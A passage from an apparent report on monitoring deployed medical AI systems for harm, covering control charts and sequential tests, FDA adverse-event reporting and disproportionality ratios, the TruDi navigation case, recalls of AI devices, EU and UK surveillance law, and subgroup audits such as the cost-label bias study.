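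If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses (5%, for example). The proof doesn't require the data to follow any particular distribution, and one version allows the mix of patients to keep changing. The loss that the test tracks must have a maximum, as errors and deaths do. When Podkopaev and Ramdas continuously recalculated ordinary confidence bounds in simulations, those bounds failed far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while their own bounds held.

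This guarantee makes the test less sensitive. In one experiment, 1,000 cases from before deployment left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points and a measured error rate of 10%, the test would raise the alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the current rate was above 17.5%.

A further weakness of the version that allows for changing patients is that it tests the average error rate since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 10,000 patients and 20% after that. With a tolerance of five points, the average does not reach 15% until another 10,000 patients have passed. The CUSUM's floor prevents early good results from building up and offsetting later errors in this way.

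A hospital can avoid it by starting a new test at every patient and raising the alarm when any of these tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1 ÷ δ patients before a false alarm, so guaranteeing the 9,600 patients of Steiner's chart would require a δ of about 0.0001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method that can also detect increases in a model's error. Smaller increases are again expected to take longer to detect.

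All these tests need true labels, though the labels can arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to shorten the wait while still controlling false alarms. Prediction-powered methods generally use a second model to guess the labels of most cases, then correct for its mistakes with a smaller set of true labels. In a hospital, the patients with true labels would need to be a random sample, because the correction could be badly wrong if only patients who set off an alert had a confirmatory test.

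These guarantees concern false alarms about whatever the hospital measures, and do not protect against a poor label or against performativity that makes a helpful system look inaccurate. A hospital could instead give the test each patient's outcome minus the expected risk, and check whether the average had risen above zero. The test would then monitor deaths, but it would depend on the risk model, as a CUSUM does.

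Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on simulated data and on distorted pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Shifting the digits slightly hurt the model's performance more than blurring them did, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Changes that affect a medical AI system's performance may be equally hard to see.

### The cost of monitoring many groups

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if there are enough charts. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run CUSUM charts on deaths in English hospitals. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, describe 135 trusts with charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures each. The researchers set each limit to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. The expected number of false alarms is:

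135 × 122 × 0.001 ≈ 16 a year

Cecil and colleagues round this up to 17 false alarms a year, and give 49 over three years. The charts produced 255 signals between January 2011 and November 2013, so chance may account for up to 19% of them. At the usual 5% level, the charts would have produced more than 800 false alarms a year, which would have hidden the real signals.

The 19% covers only chance, and leaves out signals that come from poor recording of patients' illnesses.

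Each chart also counts few deaths. In the three months before a signal, the average group had fewer than four deaths a month, compared with two expected. The researchers sent no letters about signals from groups with fewer than five expected deaths, or about repeat signals within nine months. They sent letters about the other 203 signals, usually about three months after the chart crossed its limit, and the hospital and the regulator could then investigate. A hospital that runs its own chart on an AI system can avoid most of that delay.

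The same arithmetic applies to a hospital with many AI systems. One with 40 systems that charts ten groups of patients for each has 400 charts. If each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, the hospital can expect one every two and a half years. At 5%, it can expect 20 a year, and staff may start to ignore the charts. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but also delay true ones, so it makes sense to keep fewer charts and use them for the systems that could do the most harm.

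### Plotting accuracy and outcomes together

A hospital can also plot a system's reported accuracy on one chart and risk-adjusted deaths on another, using the same dates for both. Both charts should plot patients by admission date, because labels and deaths are recorded at different times. Staff should mark both charts with every software update, change in coding rules and new piece of equipment.

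The death chart should include every patient for whom the system was available, even if nobody consulted it. Feng and colleagues point out that clinicians may use a system only for difficult cases. Its accuracy could then fall even though the system had not changed, while deaths among all eligible patients would be unaffected.

| Reported accuracy | Risk-adjusted deaths | Possible explanations | What to check first |
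|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important change, or harm too small to detect | How large a harm the chart could have detected by now |
| Steady | Rising | Unread or late alerts, a poor label, gaming, or a cause unrelated to the system | Whether alerts still change treatment |
| Falling | Steady | Drift, harder cases, or a system that clinicians ignore | Changes in the data and in who uses the system |
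| Falling | Falling | Treatment that prevents the predicted deaths | Whether flagged patients now get more treatment |
| Falling | Rising | A fault or drift that harms patients, or sicker patients than the records show | Recent updates and the patients' condition on arrival |
| Rising | Steady | An easier mix of test cases, a changed label, gaming, or an improvement that does not reach patients | Who entered or left the evaluation |
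| Rising | Rising | A self-fulfilling prophecy, or gaming combined with worse care | Whether doctors withhold treatment from some patients |
| Rising | Falling | A better system, or more mild cases in the records | Whether the number of recorded cases has jumped |

A chart of missed cases can detect a fall in accuracy sooner than a chart of deaths can. Suppose the sepsis system at the example hospital drops from 80% to 60% sensitivity. A CUSUM of missed cases tuned to that change, with a limit of 4.5, would signal after about 43 sepsis patients, or one month. If the system used to save six lives a year, it would now save four or five. That difference is too small for a chart of deaths at a single hospital to detect, so a steady number of deaths is not a good reason to dismiss a fall in accuracy.

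A rise in deaths while accuracy holds steady deserves at least as much attention as a rise alongside falling accuracy, because the accuracy chart would not reveal it. People who are not responsible for the system's accuracy should compile the death chart. They should set its control limit before either chart begins.

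## Trends in adverse-event reports

An adverse-event report can often show what went wrong, because the person who files it describes what the device did. A chart of deaths can show only that patients are doing worse. One detailed report of a serious fault may be enough for a manufacturer to act. Trends in the number of reports are harder to interpret, because the number depends on how often a device fails, how often doctors use it and how willing people are to report.

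### How a report reaches the FDA

In the United States, a report usually begins with a clinician who notices a problem and tells the hospital or the manufacturer. Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, describes the regulation that governs what happens next, 21 CFR Part 803. Its main duties are these:

- If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally tells only the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody.
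- The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. It has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days in certain urgent cases.
- Clinicians and patients may report to the FDA themselves, but nobody requires them to.

More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The manufacturer therefore usually writes the official account, and it may disagree with the person who complained. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one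 abnormal rhythm.

The FDA keeps these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). An entry typically gives the device, the manufacturer, the dates, the type of event, one or more codes for the problem, and a short narrative. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* summarises a study of MAUDE reports from September 2019 to December 2022. The study covers 13,587 reports of deaths, about 1.55 million of injuries and 2.87 million of malfunctions.

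AI devices account for very few adverse-event reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. That is about 290 a year, out of more than a million device reports the FDA receives annually. Only 115 of the 1,401 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a single system for all its adverse-event reports, and announced that AEMS would replace MAUDE by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports as they arrive. Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026) points out that reporting duties have not changed, and that publishing unverified reports without an initial review may distort signals.

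### Reporting ratios

Suppose surgeons use one device in 100,000 operations and file 50 reports, and use another in 10,000 operations and file 20. The second device has fewer reports but four times the reporting rate, at 20 per 10,000 operations against five. MAUDE contains the reports but not the number of operations, so nobody can calculate the rates from it.

Analysts who monitor the safety of medicines have the same problem. They get around it by asking whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Take an imaginary AI heart monitor:

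| | Missed rhythm | Any other problem | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | 30 (a) | 170 (b) | 200 |
| All other monitors | 500 (c) | 9,500 (d) | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (30 × 9,500) ÷ (170 × 500) ≈ 3.4

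Its 95% confidence interval is:

e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) ≈ 2.3 to 5.0

*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, on heart and kidney drugs, gives common thresholds for a signal. The PRR must be at least 2, with a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three reports of the problem. For the ROR, the lower end of the confidence interval must be above 1, with at least three reports. The imaginary monitor passes both tests, with a chi-squared value of about 40. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents*, on drugs for liver scarring, uses a stricter rule that also requires the ROR itself to exceed 2.

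Neither ratio measures risk. The PRR would be 3 whether the 200 reports came from a thousand patients or a million. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* makes this point about both drugs and devices, and treats the ratios as a way to generate hypotheses that better studies can test. The ratios can also miss a product that is worse in every way. If a monitor had every type of failure ten times as often as its competitors, each type would make up a normal share of its reports, and every PRR would be 1.

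### How reporting habits change the ratios

In each row of this table, the imaginary monitor misses exactly the same number of abnormal rhythms. Only the reporting changes.

| Change in reporting | Missed-rhythm reports | All reports on the monitor | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 200 | 3.0 |
| A news story prompts 30 more reports of missed rhythms | 60 | 230 | 5.2 |
| Staff rely on the AI and notice only a third as many misses | 10 | 180 | 1.1 |
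| Half of the missed-rhythm reports get a different code | 15 | 200 | 1.5 |
| The manufacturer files 400 old battery complaints | 30 | 600 | 1.0 |

The news story makes the device look worse, while each of the other three changes removes the signal. Under-reporting barely affects the ratio if people report the same fraction of every problem with every device, because the fraction cancels out. It does distort the ratio when one fault on one device is harder to see.

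Reports of AI faults may carry the wrong code or none. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an international coding system with 27 top-level categories for device problems. One of these, A11, covers all software, with or without AI. A reporter could code a missed rhythm as a software problem, inaccurate output or misuse by staff. In openFDA, the FDA's data service, the code for a computer software problem appeared 11,850 times between April and August 2026. The code for "no appropriate term available" appeared 15,295 times, and the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem appeared 72,988 times. An analyst looking for AI faults therefore has to read the narratives as well as count the codes.

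Manufacturers often file reports late. In a study of reports from 2019 to 2022, they filed 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. One manufacturer, BD, attributed its late reports to a retrospective review of two million service records, according to MedTech Dive. A sudden rise in a company's reports can therefore reflect a review of old records. Plotting events by the date they happened avoids this problem, but the most recent months will show too few events until the late reports arrive.

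Reports on high-risk devices were more often late. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest risk class and 6.9% for the lowest, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

Manufacturers can also combine many events into one summary report. For years they did this through a programme hidden from the public, which covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes how the agency let some companies continue summary reporting under unpublished exemptions.

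Alyssa Zhou and colleagues examined manufacturers' summary reports of medical device adverse events in a *BMJ* study of October 2026, described in HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). From July 2019 to June 2025, manufacturers filed 6,308 summaries containing 159,503 events, so counting each summary as one event would understate the total by a factor of about 25. More than half of the summaries (55%) missed the 30-day deadline, and 57% did not identify any problem with the device or its use. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, which hid 11,902 events.

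The study covers all devices, and 91% of the events involved the highest risk class, which includes many implants but few AI systems, so its findings may not hold for AI software. However, manufacturers of AI devices can often group reports too. Ren and colleagues classed 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reporting of malfunctions.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, a Johnson & Johnson company, had sold the device for about three years before adding machine learning to it in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports since. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. According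 to the reports, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from eight in three years (2.7 a year) to 100 in about four years (25 a year), a roughly ninefold increase. Whether the device became more dangerous depends on how much more often surgeons used it.

| Growth in operations per year | Reports per operation, compared with before |
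|---|---|
| None | 9.4 times as many |
| Threefold | 3.1 times as many |
| Sixfold | 1.6 times as many |
| Ninefold | about the same |

A ninefold increase in use would be large but possible. TruDi was new in the earlier period, so its use presumably began near zero, and hospitals postponed many elective operations in 2020 because of the pandemic. The size of the rise in reports is also uncertain, because the earlier period had only eight. If all the reports were independent, the true increase in yearly reports could plausibly be anywhere from about fivefold to 22-fold, so use would have to have grown at least about fivefold to explain it. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, which makes the range wider.

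Injuries are a better measure than malfunctions because people are more likely to report them. One report described an injury before the change, and the later reports describe at least ten injured people. But with only one earlier case, chance alone could account for nearly all of that difference.

Other changes around the same time could also explain the rise. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, and a new owner may handle complaints differently. Lawsuits can make surgeons and companies more careful to report. The machine-learning feature that Acclarent advertised identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the displayed position of an instrument, which may come from a different part of the system.

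Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, which is a fair description of what an adverse-event report can show. The company also said there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to the alleged injuries. That claim would be more convincing if Integra published how many operations have used the system.

The two patients who had strokes were suing in Texas as of February 2026, one in state court and one in federal court. One patient alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies both patients' allegations and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and a court order keeps some of the evidence secret. The same surgeon did both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence against the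 device than if two unconnected surgeons had operated.

Three kinds of record could settle most of the matter:

- The number of operations each month with each version of the software would turn the reports into rates.
- Logs from the operations in question, compared with scans of the injury, would show which functions were on and how far the displayed position was from the true one.
- Hospital records would allow a count of skull punctures, fluid leaks and artery injuries that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Analysts could compare that count for TruDi with and without machine learning, and for other navigation systems in the same years.

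If the injury rate rose at each hospital when it installed the update, but not at hospitals using other systems, that would be strong evidence against the software. If the rate stayed level, growth in use and more diligent reporting would more likely explain the rise in reports.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report because the manufacturer has usually accepted that something needs correcting. The FDA counts corrections, such as software fixes, as recalls, along with removals from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 (6.3%) of 950 AI devices, based on a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

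Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. The share is also higher because some of the devices are new. A device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could have had an early recall by November 2024, but not yet a late one. The comparison figure comes from devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2017, which probably had more time to accumulate late recalls.

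Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. A simpler possibility is that large companies sell more units, which gives hospitals more chances to find a fault. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance but not for how often hospitals used each device. It also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some faults that companies quietly corrected.

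Ren and colleagues tested whether reports give warning of a recall. They looked for each of their 903 devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No report or notice | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Recalls were ten times as common among devices with a report or notice as among those without. Some of this association is circular, because manufacturers in Europe often announce a recall by issuing a safety notice. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice. The search may have missed some because it relied on device and company names, which are often misspelled. Even so, finding no reports about its own AI system should give a hospital little reassurance.

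### Missed diagnoses that nobody reports

Clinicians can report only the faults they notice. A surgeon may see at once that an instrument is not where the screen shows it, and a radiologist can see when software has marked a healthy patch of lung. But when software misses a tumour, nothing on the screen shows the error.

Many things must happen before such a miss becomes an adverse-event report. The radiologist must also miss the tumour, or there would be no harm to report. The patient develops symptoms a year or two later and sees a doctor, perhaps at another hospital. That doctor has to look at the old scan, see that the tumour was visible and find out that software had analysed the scan. The hospital that did the scan must have kept the software's output. Then somebody has to decide that the software was at fault, even though the radiologist signed the scan report and the manufacturer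 never claimed the software would catch every tumour.

A gradual loss of accuracy is hard to detect from adverse-event reports. Suppose software reads the scans of 100 patients with cancer each year and finds 90 of the tumours, then drift lowers that to 80. Misses have doubled from 10 to 20, but each one looks like the misses that everyone expected from the start, so no single case is obviously a malfunction. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the rules for AI devices already in use, argues that the FDA's database cannot capture gradual degradation because it is not a reportable event. Researchers checked every admission to find out how many cases Epic's sepsis model was missing.

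A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale. It needs to store each output with the software's version number, and check the stored output whenever a scanned patient turns out to have cancer. It can then tell the manufacturer, for example, that misses have risen from 10 to 20 in every 100 cancers, which is more useful than an account of one missed tumour.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* recommends that regulators collect information beyond traditional adverse events, partly because AI devices can change after they reach the market. It also raises the option of a system that does not depend on reports. European law has moved partly toward such a system.

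### Legal duties to monitor and report

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Manufacturers report significant upward trends in less serious incidents | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life | From 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
| Great Britain's post-market surveillance regulations | Manufacturers monitor devices, and report serious incidents and trends | Since 16 June 2025 |
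| US 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals report individual events | Now |

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers report serious incidents one by one. Article 88 also requires them to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of other incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose patients to unacceptable risks. They must state in advance how often they expect such incidents, over what period they will count them, and how they will test for an increase.

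Suppose a manufacturer expects two complaints of a wrong instrument position per 10,000 operations. In a quarter with 20,000 operations, it would expect four. If it gets 11, the probability of at least that many by chance is about three in 1,000, so it should report a trend unless the complaints are trivial. To apply the rule, the manufacturer has to estimate how often people use its device. If it tests every quarter, it also needs to allow for repeated testing, as a control chart does.

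The regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, so drift can qualify even if no patient is known to have been harmed. But the manufacturer chooses the expected frequency of incidents. If it sets that figure high, or if clinicians report few of the misses, no trend will appear.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically, rather than wait for complaints. Most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body count as high-risk, and manufacturers can build this work into the monitoring they already do under device law. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to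 systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Because Article 72 concerns performance, a provider could comply by tracking accuracy without counting deaths.

Great Britain's rules resemble the EU's device law. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, report trends, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The limit drops to 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and to 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

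The United States has no general requirement to report trends or to monitor an AI device's accuracy after clearance. Some software also falls outside the FDA's authority, because a 2016 law exempts certain tools whose reasoning clinicians can check for themselves. The FDA issued guidance in August 2025 on plans that set out permitted updates in advance, but these plans are optional.

Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to study a particular device after sale. Coleman and Pencina (2025) note in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute think tank, that the agency regards this authority as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department responded that the FDA continues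 to recruit in this field.

Coleman and Pencina propose that hospitals using the same device pool their results in a shared registry. Software would extract erroneous outputs, safety events and poor outcomes from patient records, and send anonymous totals to the manufacturer and the FDA. The registry could also record how often each hospital used the device, making it possible to compare rates. But it would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation, but a company that suspects its device is faulty may have an incentive not to join.

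### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical device safety, has long run a network through which hospitals report problems. In August 2026 it extended the network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), and by November it had begun to receive reports of them. Hospitals can use the network for faults that the FDA does not require them to report, but someone still has to notice the faults.

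On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had also given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part and wants to measure how the devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals. If the participating hospitals record every use of a device and follow up the patients it classified as healthy, the project could find the missed diagnoses that adverse-event reports leave out.

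## Finding harm in subgroups that the average conceals

Suppose 5.0% of a hospital's patients die each year. The hospital introduces an AI system, and the rate falls to 4.5% for nine-tenths of the patients but rises to 8.0% for the rest. The overall rate still improves, to 4.85%.

| | Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 9,000 | 450 (5.0%) | 405 (4.5%) |
| One subgroup | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 80 (8.0%) |
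| All | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 485 (4.85%) |

A chart of all deaths would show only a slight improvement, but anyone who counted this subgroup separately would notice the 30 extra deaths, because chance usually shifts the yearly deaths in a group of 1,000 by about seven.

### How a group can do worse while accuracy stays level

Overall accuracy is an average too. The example hospital's sepsis system catches 400 of 500 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. It could be catching only 25 of 50 cases in one group (50%) and 375 of 450 among all other patients (83%).

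Calculating sensitivity for each group would reveal that gap, but it would not reveal cases missing from the labels. In their study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients for whom clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 50 patients in a group have sepsis, and the clinicians and the system miss the same ten. If the system catches 32 of the other 40, its reported sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity is 64%.

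Missing data can also make a system worse for one group. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes Juhn and colleagues' study of models that predict asthma in children. The error rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times that for better-off children, partly because 41% of the poorest lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others. Inaccurate measurements can have the same effect. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, under-detect low oxygen in some racial groups, and according to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, this error can affect sepsis predictions.

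A threshold that suits most patients may suit one group badly. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a Jordanian model of cardiovascular risk with an AUROC of 0.85 in women and 0.76 in men. But at a single threshold, the model flagged 76% of the women it should have, compared with 90% of the men. False alarms were far more common among men, with a specificity of 49% compared with 80% among women. Separate thresholds for women and men could even out the sensitivity.

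Staff may respond differently to equally accurate alerts depending on the patient group. If they act on three-quarters of true alerts for most patients but only a quarter for patients who need an interpreter, no accuracy measure will show the difference. The hospital can detect it by comparing the time from alert to treatment in each group.

### An algorithm that used cost as its label for illness

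The best-known case of a poor label comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

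Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme any patient who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

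At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the difference in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and that the difference in diabetes implied a 30% difference.

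The gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients' care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers point to barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

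The algorithm's accuracy measure could not have revealed any of this because it compared predicted costs with actual costs. On that measure, the algorithm performed similarly for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A larger test or a more accurate cost model would not have revealed the problem either. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to measure accuracy in the industry's main evaluation of ten such algorithms.

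The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
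| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But the algorithm trained on illness was the least accurate of the three at predicting cost, so a developer who compared them on that measure would have rejected it.

A more widely quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, based on how ill they turned out to be. That information isn't available in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

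When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The study did not measure whether anyone died for lack of a place on the programme, but it compared the scores with patients' health instead of with the label the algorithm was trained to predict. A hospital can do the same with any system that ranks patients by need.

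### A subgroup audit of Epic's second sepsis model

Wong and colleagues checked the second sepsis model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity in four health systems. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no group in which it was much higher or lower than expected from that group's sepsis rate.

That is good news about a system in hundreds of hospitals, but the audit could have missed serious problems. It compared AUROCs and typical scores, which do not show how many cases the alerts missed in each group, whether staff responded to the alerts or how many patients died. The sepsis label may also be unreliable. At MetroHealth, 1.3% of visits by Black patients and 2.3% of visits by White patients met the definition of sepsis. The Black patients may have been younger or less ill. But if clinicians ordered fewer cultures for them, some untreated sepsis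 would be recorded as no sepsis, and the model's failure to flag it would be counted as correct.

Some groups were also tiny. MetroHealth had 103,818 visits, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were in Asian patients. If the model caught 60% of those 30, its true sensitivity for Asian patients could be from about 42% to 75%. The four systems together had 198 such cases, which would narrow the range to 53% to 67%. The systems kept their patient data separate, but hospitals can add up counts without sharing records.

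Even a high score for a subgroup can mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a research model that predicts which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients, although fewer than 5% of the patients were Black. The Black patients varied more in illness and social disadvantage, and AUROC tends to be higher in a more varied group because its patients are easier to rank by risk.

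To test this explanation, the researchers compared the Black patients with White patients who had similar characteristics. The AUROC for these White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on how many they matched to each Black patient, which closed about 30% to 45% of the gap. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the matched comparison had far fewer patients, which makes significance harder to reach. The researchers suspect that inequalities in care before the model was built may have inflated its apparent accuracy in Black patients. A hospital should therefore not take a group's high AUROC as proof that the system serves that group well.

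### Which subgroups to check

Subgroup checks usually start with protected characteristics such as age, sex, race and disability, but they are possible only if the hospital records them. The Jordanian researchers could check for differences only by sex, because the records did not include ethnicity or income.

A model can perform worse for patients with a combination of characteristics than for patients with any one of them. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of an Epic model used in planning end-of-life care. Among cancer inpatients, the model had lower sensitivity for Hispanic patients, especially men, and its predicted risks were also less accurate for them. The outcome was about as common among Hispanic patients as among others, so comparing outcome rates would not have revealed the problem.

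Hospitals should also compare results by site and equipment. In a randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts, patients at some hospitals died more often with the alerts than without them. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends comparing results by scanner manufacturer, type of ECG machine and image quality, as well as by patient group. Otherwise, a fault that affects one manufacturer's scanners could look like a problem with the patients who live near the hospitals that bought them.

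Dividing patients by illness severity is also useful, because a system can help those with obvious disease while delaying care for those with milder signs. As with risk adjustment, the hospital should measure severity by patients' condition on arrival, before the system can affect it.

A computer can also search for groups that nobody thought to check, such as women over 70 who arrive at night. But the worst group in a large search will look bad even if the system has harmed nobody. Suppose a hospital divides 10,000 patients into 50 groups of 200, and every patient has a 5% risk of death. The group with the most deaths will typically have about 17 deaths, a rate of 8.5%. The hospital can check whether a group's high death rate is due to chance by counting deaths among the next patients who fit the same description.

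### How many patients a subgroup needs

Suppose a group's expected death rate is p₀ and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁, using one test at the 5% level. The number of patients it needs is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rise from 5% to 8%, the square roots are 0.218 and 0.271, so the numerator is about 0.43. Dividing that by 0.03² (0.0009) gives about 480 patients.

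This assumes that the hospital knows the expected rate precisely, for example from a risk-adjustment model fitted to many patients. If it can compare only with the group's own earlier deaths, chance affects both counts, and the hospital needs more than twice as many patients in each period.

| Death rate rises from 5% to | Patients needed if the expected rate is known | Patients needed in each period for a before-and-after comparison |
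|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,900 | 8,200 |
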